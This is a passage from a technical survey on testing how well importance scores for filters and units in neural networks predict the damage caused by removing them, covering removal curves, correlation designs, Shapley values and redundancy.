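| Images corrected | 12% at about 30 filters, then fewer | Rose much more slowly | Some, but fewer than random |

The high-scoring filters clearly contributed more to the wrong answers than random filters did. The evidence that removing them restores the right answer is weaker. Confidence in the true class changed by a few percentage points at most, far less than the drop in confidence in the wrong class, so most of the probability that the wrong class lost must have gone to other wrong classes.

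The formula for the score suggests a reason. If a filter has weights $w_i$ and the loss has gradients $g_i$ with respect to them, setting the weights to zero changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\sum_i w_i g_i$$

The score uses only the sizes of the gradients. If a weight of 0.1 has a gradient of +5, setting it to zero lowers the loss by about 0.5. If the gradient is −5, the score is the same, but setting the weight to zero raises the loss by about 0.5, because the weight should be larger. A high score therefore identifies filters that should change, but not whether their weights should shrink. Levin and colleagues note that removal destroys a filter's function instead of correcting it, and that some of the most sensitive filters may be essential. They also fine-tuned a few of the highest-scoring filters on one misclassified image, and this corrected other images that the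 network had got wrong for similar reasons. Fine-tuning can move each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so it tests this score more fairly than removal does.

Their removal method may also leave a filter with a constant nonzero output. They set the filter's weights and the batch-normalisation bias $\beta$ to zero, and write that the next layer then always receives zeros. By the batch-normalisation formula given earlier, however, the output in evaluation mode is $-\gamma\mu/\sigma$, which is zero only if the stored mean $\mu$ is zero. With the values used there, the filter would output 0.8 at every position. They removed the random and lowest-scoring filters in the same way, so the comparison between the groups is still useful evidence, but some of the measured effect may come from these constants.

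The follow-up study repeated the test with the same kind of network and removed up to 50 filters. Confidence in the wrong class fell by 25%, while random removal hardly reduced it. Up to 12% of the misclassified images were then classified correctly, the same proportion as in the original study. Unexpectedly, *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory* also reports that zeroing random filters helped the network to classify these images.

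Removing any filters is likely to produce some improvement, because both studies used only images that the network had misclassified. The number of correct answers started at zero and could not fall. Many of these mistakes are near misses, in which the true class has almost as high a logit as the wrong one, so an arbitrary disturbance will correct some of them. The evidence for the score is therefore the difference between the 12% figure and the result for random filters, rather than the 12% alone.

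Neither result shows that deleting the high-scoring filters would make a better classifier. The ranking differs from image to image and requires the true label, so nobody could use it to correct the network's prediction for an unlabeled image. Deleting one fixed group of filters for all images would also affect images that the network already classifies correctly.

### Removing low-scoring filters and expecting no change

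The converse test removes the filters that a score marks as unimportant and checks whether the output stays the same. This leaves only the high-scoring filters, so it tests whether they are sufficient for the prediction, while removing them tests whether they are necessary. Melander and colleagues ran both tests. When they kept only the channels with the highest weights for a class, the network still classified that class accurately, but no others.

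KL divergence is the best measure for testing the claim that removing low-scoring filters changes nothing, because it registers any shift among the classes. Averages of signed changes can hide shifts, since increases and decreases cancel. In the experiment by Levin and colleagues, removing the lowest-scoring filters had no effect on average confidence in the wrong class but corrected the predictions for a noticeable number of images, so some predictions must have changed a good deal. Computing the KL divergence for each image before averaging would have revealed this, because KL divergence is never negative and the values cannot cancel.

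A small drop in accuracy after removing low-scoring filters is weak evidence for the score unless removing random filters causes a larger drop. Shu's compression results for ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network from 2022, show why. Removing 90% of the last-layer channels, chosen by covariance volume, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 88.23% to 87.50%. Choosing the channels at random gave 87.51%. The network had so many interchangeable channels that keeping nearly any tenth of them preserved most of its accuracy.

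The score began to matter only when very few channels were left. With 98% removed, accuracy was 82.20% for covariance volume, 80.17% for energy and 80.72% for random selection (standard deviation 0.46 points), so energy was no better than chance. With the same share removed from a ResNet-50 classifying dog breeds, accuracy was 81.18% for covariance volume, 80.05% for energy and only 54.93% for random selection. A converse test is informative only if enough filters are removed for random selection to fail.

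Shu retrained the classifier for each of these selections, so the results cannot show that the original network does not use its low-scoring channels. Testing that claim requires keeping the later layers unchanged, as in the cat-tail experiment, where removing the lowest-scoring 40% of the channels left the probability at 0.94, compared with 0.90 for random channels. The tester also has to decide beforehand how large a change can be and still count as no effect, since almost any removal changes the output a little.

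## Correlating scores with the damage

A removal curve shows whether the filters at the top of a ranking matter more than those at the bottom. Correlating scores with damage also tests the order in between. Researchers either remove filters one at a time and compare each filter's score with the damage its removal causes, or remove random sets of filters and compare the sum of each set's scores with the damage.

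### One filter at a time

Dhamdhere and colleagues used the single-filter design to test conductance on GoogLeNet, where they scored 5,484 filters. For each of 100 ImageNet validation images, they removed the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time, and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. They repeated this for three other scores, using each score's own top ten filters, and computed Pearson correlations between score and logit drop.

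| Score | Correlation with logit drop |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

The network changed its prediction after an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters were removed together. The maximum was 16, and only three images needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction on only 5 of the 100 images.

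Gradient times activation has the highest correlation, but this test favours it because the score is a first-order estimate of the effect of removing the filter. Dhamdhere and colleagues point this out, comparing the removals to a discrete gradient. They designed the test to distinguish gradient times activation and conductance from internal influence and activation, not from each other.

Another test in the same paper reversed the order of the top two scores. The researchers trained small classifiers to tell five classes apart using only the filters that each score ranked highest. With ten filters, accuracy over four such tasks was 81.58% for conductance and 76.01% for gradient times activation. However, this test measures how much information the filters carry about the class, not how much the network relies on them.

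Testing only the ten highest-scoring filters also tends to lower the correlation, because their scores are similar. If the scores and logit drops of all 5,484 filters followed a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.9, the correlation among the top ten would be only about 0.5. The reduction would be smaller if a few filters had extreme scores, so one cannot simply correct the published values for it.

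The four correlations also cover different filters, because each was computed on the ten filters selected using that score. A score that picked out the ten filters whose removal does the most damage, but ranked them in the wrong order, would have a lower correlation than one that picked out ten minor filters and ranked them well. A fairer comparison would test every score on the same filters, drawn at random from the whole network.

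*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), a study of language models, covers more of the range of scores by testing five components from each layer, spread across that range. It measures how much worse the model predicts text without each one. Average rank correlations within layers were between 0.72 and 0.96, depending on the model and component type. Sampling evenly across the scores includes more extreme components than random sampling would, which tends to raise the correlation, so a random sample gives a better estimate of the correlation across all components.

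### Scores that already contain the answer

Some scores pass the single-filter test by construction. *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression* (Abbasi-Asl and Yu, 2017) defines a filter's importance as the fall in classification accuracy from removing it. If a tester removes the same filters in the same way and measures accuracy on the same images, the correlation is exactly 1. To learn anything, the tester has to change the images, the replacement value, the output measure or the number of filters removed together.

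Abbasi-Asl and Yu removed many filters together, choosing at each step the filter whose removal reduced accuracy the least. After they removed half the filters in a single AlexNet layer without retraining, accuracy was 16% to 25% higher than when they ranked filters by their average outgoing weights. The definition of the score doesn't guarantee this result, because the effect of removing half a layer can differ greatly from the sum of the effects of removing each filter alone. But the comparison favours their method, because both the method and the comparison measure accuracy after filters are removed.

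A score can also look circular when it isn't. *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference* (Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues, 2018) ranks filters by the accuracy lost when each is set to zero, but it zeroes them in a simplified copy of the network. The copy reduces each activation map to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values, and predicts that number from the corresponding numbers in the previous layer. The data for fitting these predictions include runs in which the researchers zeroed a random 10% of a layer's filters.

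The ranking is therefore reliable only to the extent that the copy matches the network. On CIFAR-10, the copy of VGG-19 had an accuracy of 90.2%, close to the network's own 91%. The copy of ResNet-32 reached only 72.7%, compared with 92.4% for the network. The copy of LeNet-5, a small early network, reached 83.0%, compared with 70.6% for the network. Because of that gap, the copy and LeNet-5 must give different answers on at least 12% of the images, so damage to one is weak evidence of damage to the other. Narendra and colleagues list the most and least important filters of VGG-19 but do not test the score against the effect of removing filters from VGG-19 itself.

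Correlating gradient times activation with the damage is partly circular, because the score already contains an estimate of that damage. A high correlation shows that the estimate is accurate, which is useful because a single backward pass provides the gradients for all 5,484 filters on an image, whereas removing each filter in turn takes 5,484 extra runs of the network. However, the correlation doesn't show that the score captures anything about importance beyond what removal measures.

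### Random sets of filters

Shah and colleagues used the other design. If scores describe what each filter contributes, adding them up should predict what happens when many filters are missing. For a single image, the test has four steps:

1. Choose a random set of filters, such as 5% of the network.
2. Set their weights to zero, run the image and record the margin of the correct class.
3. Predict the margin by adding up the scores of the remaining filters.
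4. Repeat with many other sets and compute the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured margins.

The final result is the average of these correlations over many images. With $w_i$ for the score of filter $i$, $S$ for the removed set and $b$ for a constant, the prediction is

$$\hat m(S) = b + \sum_{i \notin S} w_i$$

The values of $w_i$ can come from any score. Shah and colleagues also propose their own score, COAR, which they fit by regression. They measure the margin after removing each of thousands of random sets of filters, then choose the scores and the constant that minimise the squared prediction errors. The test uses sets that were not used in the fitting.

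They applied this to the 2,306 filters of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and the 22,720 filters of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They fitted each image's scores to 50,000 sets of 10% of the filters for ResNet-18, and to 100,000 sets of 5% (1,136 filters) for ResNet-50. They compared the regression scores with the leave-one-out effect, a gradient estimate of that effect, conductance and internal influence.

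| Network | Filters removed | Regression | Leave-one-out | Gradient estimate | Conductance | Internal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5% | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
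| ResNet-50 | 10% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

These values come from the paper's chart. Its text gives 0.74 and 0.70 for the first two regression results.

The leave-one-out effect would get a perfect correlation in the single-filter test, because that test measures this effect. Here its correlation is only 0.34 on ResNet-50 with 5% of the filters removed, because a filter's effect depends on which other filters are present.

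Regression instead estimates the average effect of removing a filter when a random 5% or 10% of the network is also missing. Shah and colleagues found that the scores predict best when the test removes about the same share of filters as the fitting did. On ResNet-50, scores fitted to 5% removals did better for small sets, and those fitted to 10% removals did better for large ones. For claims about a filter's role in the intact network, the leave-one-out effect is still the better standard, despite its lower correlation in this table.

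The regression scores also have an advantage over the others because the researchers fitted them to the same kind of removal that the test uses. Testing on new sets prevents the scores from doing well merely by overfitting to the old ones, but it doesn't remove this advantage. The 0.65 is therefore best read as evidence that adding up scores works moderately well in ResNet-50.

Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 in GoogLeNet and zero in ResNet-50, but the two experiments differed in more than the network. Shah and colleagues tested all the filters instead of the top ten, removed them in sets instead of one at a time, measured the margin instead of one logit, and zeroed weights instead of outputs. The results do not show which difference matters most, but a good result in the single-filter test does not guarantee a good result with random sets.

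On ResNet-50, regression takes 100,000 runs per image, compared with 22,720 for the leave-one-out effects. But Shah and colleagues found that regression still beat leave-one-out with a fifth of the runs (20,000) on ResNet-50 and a tenth on ResNet-18.

Random sets rarely contain most of the filters that matter to a particular class, so Shah and colleagues also used their scores to choose filters deliberately. Using ten images of chain-link fences and 50 random images, they selected the eight filters in ResNet-50 that mattered most to the fences relative to the random images. Removing these filters lowered accuracy on the fence class from 66% to 20% but preserved overall accuracy.

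Later work extends the approach beyond filters. *Building Bridges, Not Walls* (2025), a survey, places it alongside methods that trace predictions to parts of the input or to the training data. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) predicts the effect of removing regions of an image. For each training example, it measures the effects of removing 32 random combinations of regions, and it learns one weight for each attention head. Training maximises the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured effects. This correlation ignores scale, so this kind of training can produce predictions that are in the right proportion to one another but all ten times too large.

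### Damage to all classes or to one

Researchers have disagreed about whether class selectivity indicates importance, largely because they define damage differently. Morcos and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.428 between the selectivity and the importance of filters in networks trained on CIFAR-10. More selective filters tended to matter less, and they concluded that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this for overall accuracy but found that selectivity did predict the damage to the most affected class.

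Both can be true because a large loss in one class out of 365 barely changes the average. Even the 50% loss on waterfalls lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.14 percentage points if no other class changes. If removing a filter lowers accuracy by one point in every class, overall accuracy also falls by one point, about seven times as much, although no class suffers badly. Measuring overall accuracy therefore puts any score that favours specialised filters at a disadvantage.

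Leavitt and Morcos suggest in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that the results could also conflict because studies relied on removing single units, when other units may carry the same information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues, who also found that selective units were no more important than others when removed one at a time. When they removed many units together, selectivity seemed mildly beneficial.

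Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training instead of removing filters. In a follow-up, they found that reducing selectivity made networks more robust to natural corruptions of the images. This approach can show whether networks benefit from selective units, but not which filters a network trained without the penalty relies on.

Zhou and colleagues' two results differ only in how damage is measured, so redundancy is not needed to explain them, though it may explain the results of removing many units together. A filter's selectivity for waterfalls suggests that it matters for recognising waterfalls, so the fairest test is to remove the filter and measure the damage to that class.

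Ideally, the tester should identify each filter's preferred class on one set of images and measure the damage to that class on another. Choosing the worst-hit class after the removal exaggerates the damage. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a single changed prediction moves a class's accuracy by two percentage points. Among 1,000 classes, a few will probably lose several points by chance.

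Overall accuracy can also hide widespread losses. Abbasi-Asl and Yu removed filters from single AlexNet layers until overall accuracy had fallen from 57% to about 54%. Depending on the layer, only 37% to 49% of the classes stayed within 3% of their original accuracy or improved. The rest lost more than 3%, but classes that lost less or improved partly offset those losses in the average.

### Why average activation need not predict average damage

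Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, derive a formula that helps explain why activation is such a weak guide. They study features of language models, but the same reasoning applies to filters. For a single value, let $a$ be the activation on an image and $g$ the gradient of the output with respect to it. Setting the value to zero lowers the output by approximately $a \times g$. The average drop over many images is then

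$$\mathbb{E}[a g] = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[g] + \mathrm{Cov}(a, g)$$

For a whole activation map, the total drop is the sum of the drops at each position. Mean activation gives only $\mathbb{E}[a]$. It omits the average gradient and the covariance, which measures whether the filter tends to fire on the images where the output is most sensitive to it.

In the following example, two filters fire with a value of 2 on half of the images and 0 on the rest.

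| | Gradient when firing | Gradient when silent | Mean activation | Mean gradient | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Filter B | −1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Filters A and B have the same mean activation and the same mean gradient, but removing A lowers the output and removing B raises it, entirely because of the covariance. Guo and colleagues found that in four language models, the covariance was larger than the mean-activation term for a substantial share of the features they examined. It can be especially large for features that rarely fire.

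They then removed single features and compared the effects with two predictions. Where the removal had any effect, the gradient prediction had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A prediction from the statistical relation between activation and output had the right sign in only 17% to 35%. This is worse than guessing, largely because they counted a prediction of zero as wrong and the statistical method used only the last position in the text, where many features never fire.

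Guo and colleagues also show that observing activations and outputs on ordinary inputs cannot, in general, determine the effect of removing a unit. Suppose two units always have the same value, and the output copies only the second. The first unit's activation predicts the output perfectly, but removing that unit has no effect. A network that copied the first unit instead would have the same activations and outputs on every ordinary input. This limitation applies to mean activation, class selectivity and frequency tagging.

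Melander and colleagues suggest that in the later layers of their vision transformer, the most influential information may have moved to the path that carries values from block to block. The units inside the blocks may then represent the target classes more clearly but have less effect on the prediction. A score based on activations can still correlate well with damage in a particular network, but it isn't guaranteed to.

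### Pearson or rank correlation

Pearson's coefficient gives the most weight to filters with extreme values, while Spearman's gives every filter's rank equal weight, so the two can differ widely. Suppose a network has 1,000 filters, ten of which have a score of 10 and lower the class probability by 0.5 when removed. The other 990 have scores between 0 and 1 and lower the probability by between 0 and 0.01, with no relation between score and drop. Pearson's correlation is then about 0.96, but Spearman's is only about 0.03.

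Both values describe the data accurately, because the score identifies the ten filters that matter but cannot order the other 990. Pearson's coefficient is more useful here for explaining a prediction, and the rank correlation is more useful for deciding which of the remaining filters to delete first. A scatter plot of score against damage shows the whole pattern, including whether one or two filters are responsible for a high Pearson correlation.

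Neither coefficient tests whether a score has the right scale. Predictions that are always twice the actual damage still have a correlation of 1 with it. This doesn't matter for a score that only ranks filters. But gradient times activation and the regression scores predict the size of the change in the output, so the tester should also report the average prediction error, or the slope of the line that best fits damage against prediction.

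### Differences between layers

Pooling filters from different layers can make a bad score look good. Suppose a tester removes three filters from each of two layers.

| Layer | Scores | Probability drops |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 1, 2, 3 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Late | 11, 12, 13 | 0.13, 0.12, 0.11 |

Within each layer, removing a higher-scoring filter does less damage, so both correlations are −1. Pooling all six filters raises the rank correlation to 0.54 and Pearson's correlation to 0.95. The pooled values are high only because the late layer has both larger scores and larger drops.

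If every filter receives the average score of its layer, 2 or 12, the pooled Pearson correlation is 0.99 and the rank correlation is 0.88. Both are higher than the correlations for the actual scores, so a filter's own score predicts the damage less well than the layer it is in.

The usual solution is to compute a correlation within each layer and average the results, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* does alongside its pooled correlations. If the score is meant to compare filters across the whole network, the pooled correlation matters too, but it should be higher than the correlation obtained from layer averages alone. The same baseline would be useful for random sets of filters. These sets contain different numbers of filters from each layer by chance, so a score that only identifies the sensitive layers could still predict some of the damage.

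### Combining images

Pooling results across images can create the same false correlation as pooling them across layers. If the two groups in the table were two photographs, one classified with high confidence and the other with low, pooling them would again give a Pearson correlation of 0.95, even though the score ranks the filters backwards within each. For a local score, the tester should compute a separate correlation across the filters for each image and average the results, as Shah and colleagues do. For a global score, which has one value per filter, the tester should average each filter's damage over the images and then compute a single correlation.

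The uncertainty in the result depends mainly on the number of images. An experiment with 100 images and 1,000 filters gives 100,000 score-damage pairs, but the pairs from one image are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of about 0.003 for a correlation near zero. If the correlations for single images have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is 0.02, more than six times as large.

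Bootstrapping takes this into account if the tester resamples whole images. In each round, the tester draws 100 images at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the filter results for each image drawn, and recomputes the correlation. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the correlations give an interval. To compare two scores, the tester computes both correlations on the same images in each round and takes the difference.

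Dhamdhere and colleagues report 25th and 75th percentiles of 0.38 and 0.61 for internal influence. If these describe the spread across images and the spread is roughly a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 0.17. With 100 images, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 0.45 to 0.52. Conductance scored 0.79, so the gap between the two scores is unlikely to result from the choice of images, although they were tested on different filters.

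For a global score, errors in the measured damage also limit the correlation. To estimate this limit, the tester can split the images into two halves and correlate the filters' average damage in one half with that in the other. If this correlation is 0.6, a standard formula, $2r/(1+r)$, gives a reliability of 0.75 for the full set. A score that matched the true average damage perfectly would then be expected to have a correlation of only about 0.87 with the measured damage, the square root of 0.75.

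All these intervals describe a single trained network. Claiming that a score works for an architecture in general requires training several networks from different starting weights and repeating the test on each.

### Significance and usefulness

With thousands of filters, even a useless correlation can be statistically significant. If the true correlation is zero and there are $n$ independent filters, the standard error is

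$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

If the 22,720 filters of ResNet-50 were independent, the standard error of the correlation would be about 0.0066. A correlation of 0.05 would then be 7.5 standard errors from zero, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But the filters are not independent, so the evidence would be weaker than this calculation suggests. Shuffling the scores among the filters within each layer and recomputing the correlation many times gives a better idea of what chance can produce, because it preserves the differences between layers.

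Significance shows only that a correlation is probably not zero. Squaring Pearson's coefficient gives the share of the variation in damage that a straight line through the scores can account for, and for 0.05 this is 0.25%. Another way to judge the size is to pick two filters at random and ask how often the one with the higher score does more damage. If score and damage follow a joint bell curve with correlation $r$, the probability is

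$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This gives 86% for a correlation of 0.9 and 67% for 0.5. For 0.05 it gives 51.6%, so an engineer who used the score to choose which of two filters to delete would do only slightly better than a coin toss.

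## Filters that duplicate or depend on one another

A useful filter can have a leave-one-out effect near zero if another filter does the same job. Removing filters one at a time can also overstate a filter's importance, because two filters that only work together can each seem responsible for the whole result.

### Two toy cases

Suppose a network's output depends on two filters whose values, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are both 1, and removing a filter sets its value to 0. If the output is $\min(1, f_1 + f_2)$, either filter is enough, but if it is $f_1 \times f_2$, the network needs both.

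| | $\min(1, f_1 + f_2)$ | $f_1 \times f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both filters | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing $f_1$ alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing $f_2$ alone | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two single losses | 0 | 2 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, a tester who removes one filter at a time would conclude that neither matters. In the second, the single effects add up to 2, although there is only 1 to lose. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure such discrepancies with an interaction term. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the effects of removing each filter alone and $D_{12}$ is the effect of removing both, then

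$$I_{12} = D_{12} - D_1 - D_2$$

The interaction is +1 for the duplicates, −1 for the filters that depend on each other, and zero if the effects are additive.

Both signs occur in trained networks. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units from a small fully connected network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Removing pairs of units did more harm than the sum of the single removals, which suggests that some units compensated for each other. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the opposite for features of a model trained on biological cells. Removing two features from the same biological pathway typically had only 0.74 times the effect of the sum of the two single removals. The paper calls this redundancy, but in the toy cases filters that depend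 on each other produce this pattern, so readers cannot infer the sign from the word "redundancy" alone.

Scores computed for one filter at a time can also miss information that filters carry only in combination. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) gives the example of two neurons, each on or off, where the class is 1 if exactly one of them is on. Each neuron alone may carry no information about the class, so a score based on that information would be zero for both, even though together they determine the class.

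### The Shapley value

One way to account for the other filters is to remove all the filters one at a time, in random order, and record how much the output falls with each removal. A filter's Shapley value is the average fall it causes over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced this measure in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members.

Two filters can be removed in only two orders, so a filter's Shapley value is the average of the loss from removing it first and the loss from removing it second. For $\min(1, f_1 + f_2)$, removing $f_1$ first causes no loss and removing it second causes a loss of 1, so its value is 0.5. For $f_1 \times f_2$, the losses are 1 and 0, so its value is again 0.5. The value of $f_2$ is also 0.5 in both cases, so the two filters' values add up to the total loss of 1.

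In general, let $N$ be the set of all $n$ filters and $V(S)$ the output, or the accuracy, when only the filters in $S$ remain. The Shapley value of filter $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The fraction averages the filter's effect over all sets of the same size, and the factor $1/n$ then averages over the sizes.

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, describe a unit's Shapley value as the expected rise in loss from removing that unit after a random set of others. They test it on a tiny network that outputs the larger of two numbers, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 10. One unit supplies half the sum of the two numbers. Two more supply half the difference, one when the first number is larger and the other when the second is. A fourth unit has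 no effect.

| Unit | Rise in squared error when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Half the sum | 29.17 | 37.5 |
| Half the difference, first number larger | 2.08 | 6.25 |
| Half the difference, second number larger | 2.08 | 6.25 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 33.3 | 50 |

Removing all four units raises the error by 50, and only the Shapley values add up to that amount. The weight norm gives the useless unit a positive score because it doesn't depend on what happens to the unit's output. Scores that use the gradient of the loss are zero for every unit, because the intact network makes no errors and its loss is at the minimum.

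The Shapley value is 0.5 for each filter in both toy cases, so it cannot distinguish duplicates from filters that depend on each other. It also divides credit among duplicates. If ten filters do the same job and any one of them is enough, each gets 0.1. A lone filter with a value of 0.2 then ranks above all ten, although removing all ten reduces performance five times as much as removing that one.

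A Shapley value of zero does not guarantee that removing the filter is harmless either. Ghorbani and Zou mention a case where the network performs well only if two neurons are both present or both absent. If performance is 1 in those two situations and 0 when only one neuron is present, removing the first neuron lowers performance by 1 and removing the second restores it. Both Shapley values are then zero.

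Conductance also shares credit between filters. In both toy cases, if the two filters' activations rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the image fades in, each filter has a conductance of 0.5. Gradient times activation gives 0 for each duplicate and 1 for each filter in the product, which matches the leave-one-out effects. Gradient times activation would therefore do better than conductance and the Shapley value in a test that removes one filter at a time, even though all three scores are computed correctly.

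### Neuron Shapley

Computing exact Shapley values requires the output for every possible set of filters. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 15 to 20 units. Ghorbani and Zou estimated them for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier from 2015, by sampling:

1. Put all the filters in a random order and remove them one by one, replacing each filter's output with its mean. After each removal, measure accuracy on a batch of 128 images.
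2. Stop when accuracy falls below a set floor, and count the remaining filters' effects in that order as zero.
3. Average each filter's effects over many orders and compute a confidence interval for the average.
4. Take further measurements only for filters whose interval still includes the 100th-highest value, since the aim is to find the top 100.

The floor matters because Inception-v3 stops working after losing about 10% of its filters at random. Most orders ended before 1,500 removals, so the estimates mainly describe a filter's effect when less than a tenth of the filters are missing. These conditions are close to those under which Shah and colleagues fitted their regression scores. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the fourth step cut the number of measurements to 8.7% of what plain sampling needed, and the rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988.

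Ghorbani and Zou computed the scores on half of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and tested them on the other half. Removing the ten highest-scoring filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 left the network no better than chance. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. Ranking filters by conductance required about twice as many removals for a similar drop in accuracy.

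Twenty filters are about 0.1% of the network, so the ranking identified filters that the network depends on heavily. However, the random filters came from the whole network, while the 100 highest-scoring ones tended to be in the early layers, so some of the difference may come from the choice of layer.

They also computed values for single classes, based on the share of a class's images that the network recognised. To find filters specific to a class, they first left out the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. The results for the class *carousel* were as follows.

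| Filters removed | Accuracy on *carousel*, Shapley ranking | Accuracy on *carousel*, conductance ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 20% | 64% |
| Top 20 | 8% | 40% |

Each class had only 25 test images, so one image changes the class's accuracy by four percentage points. After ten filters were removed in order of Shapley value, the network still recognised 5 of the 25 carousels, compared with 16 when they were removed in order of conductance. This difference is large but comes from one class. For *carousel*, *zebra*, *police van* and *dumbbell*, removing the top 40 filters by Shapley value sharply reduced accuracy on that class but not overall accuracy. One of the critical filters for *dumbbell* responded to people with bare arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

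Unlike an absolute score, a Shapley value can be negative, which means the filter makes performance worse. Ghorbani and Zou calculated Shapley values for the filters of a SqueezeNet that classified faces as male or female and often misclassified black women. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy over the four groups in the test set from 84.9% to 91.7%. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance gave an average of 88.7%.

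Another experiment used Shapley values to rank Inception-v3's filters by how much they help an attacker fool the network with altered images. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for ordinary accuracy, so a filter's Shapley value depends heavily on the measure of performance.

#### A network trained with filter dropout

Ghorbani and Zou suspected that the results depended on how a network was trained. They trained a second SqueezeNet on the face images with filter dropout, which switches off each filter with a probability of one half during training. Its accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 98.0% for the first network.

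The Shapley values in the new network were closer to zero, and removing its highest-scoring filters did less damage. The network also tolerated losing almost half of its filters when the lowest-scoring ones were removed first. One would expect these results if dropout makes filters duplicate one another's work, because the Shapley value is then divided among the copies. Removing the top 30 filters still ruined the network, so it still depended on a few filters, although duplication had reduced that dependence.

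#### What favours the Shapley value

The test gives the Shapley value an advantage over conductance. Like the regression scores of Shah and colleagues, Shapley values are computed using the same kind of removal as the test, which here means holding filters' outputs at their means. Conductance instead predicts changes in a class's output relative to a black image, and its scores in the test of overall accuracy came from only 100 images.

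Comparing Shapley values with leave-one-out effects is fairer, because both use the same replacement and the same measure of performance. Ghorbani and Zou made this comparison for the four classes and found that removing filters by Shapley ranking reduced performance more. This is better evidence that averaging over groups helps.

The method is still in use. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) adapts the sampling procedure to networks that learn a series of tasks. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) measures each unit's contribution to the whole output instead of to a single performance score, so the contribution of a unit in an image generator is itself an image.

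### Backups that start working after a removal

The duplicates in the toy case behave the same way before and after the removal. In other networks, a later part changes its behaviour when an earlier one is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of language models, describes how this self-repair can make removal underestimate a part's importance.

Gong and colleagues examine a well-known example in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of name-completion sentence as Li and Janson. Three attention heads normally help the model produce the correct name, but removing all three changes the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

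A backup filter, which takes over when the main filter is removed, can be completely inactive in the intact network. Such a filter can provably have the same activation, gradient and leave-one-out effect as a useless one. No score computed from those quantities can then distinguish the two, so the only way to find the backup is to remove the main filter first.

Removing a filter can change how filters in later layers respond. If the removed filter was keeping a later one below the ReLU threshold, the later filter may become active and compensate for the loss. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) suspect similar compensation in a classifier that detects malicious prompts, where removing six dominant attention heads had only a moderate effect. They did not test this explanation, and ordinary convolutional networks have no attention heads.

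### Why a null result is weak evidence

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that redundancy can hide a part's importance even without self-repair. In the theory, a network adds up the contributions of several parts and outputs answer A if the total is positive and B if it is negative.

Suppose a network answers A when its total is positive and B when it is negative. On an input whose correct answer is B, three parts each contribute −0.5 and the rest of the network contributes +0.5, for a total of −1. Removing one part raises the total to −0.5, so the answer is still B. Removing all three raises it to +0.5, which changes the answer to A. Now suppose each part contributes +1 on a matching input whose answer is A. Copying that value into just one part on the first input raises the total from −1 to +0.5, which also changes the answer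 to A. Any one part can therefore change the answer when it is given its value from the other input, even though removing that part alone does not.

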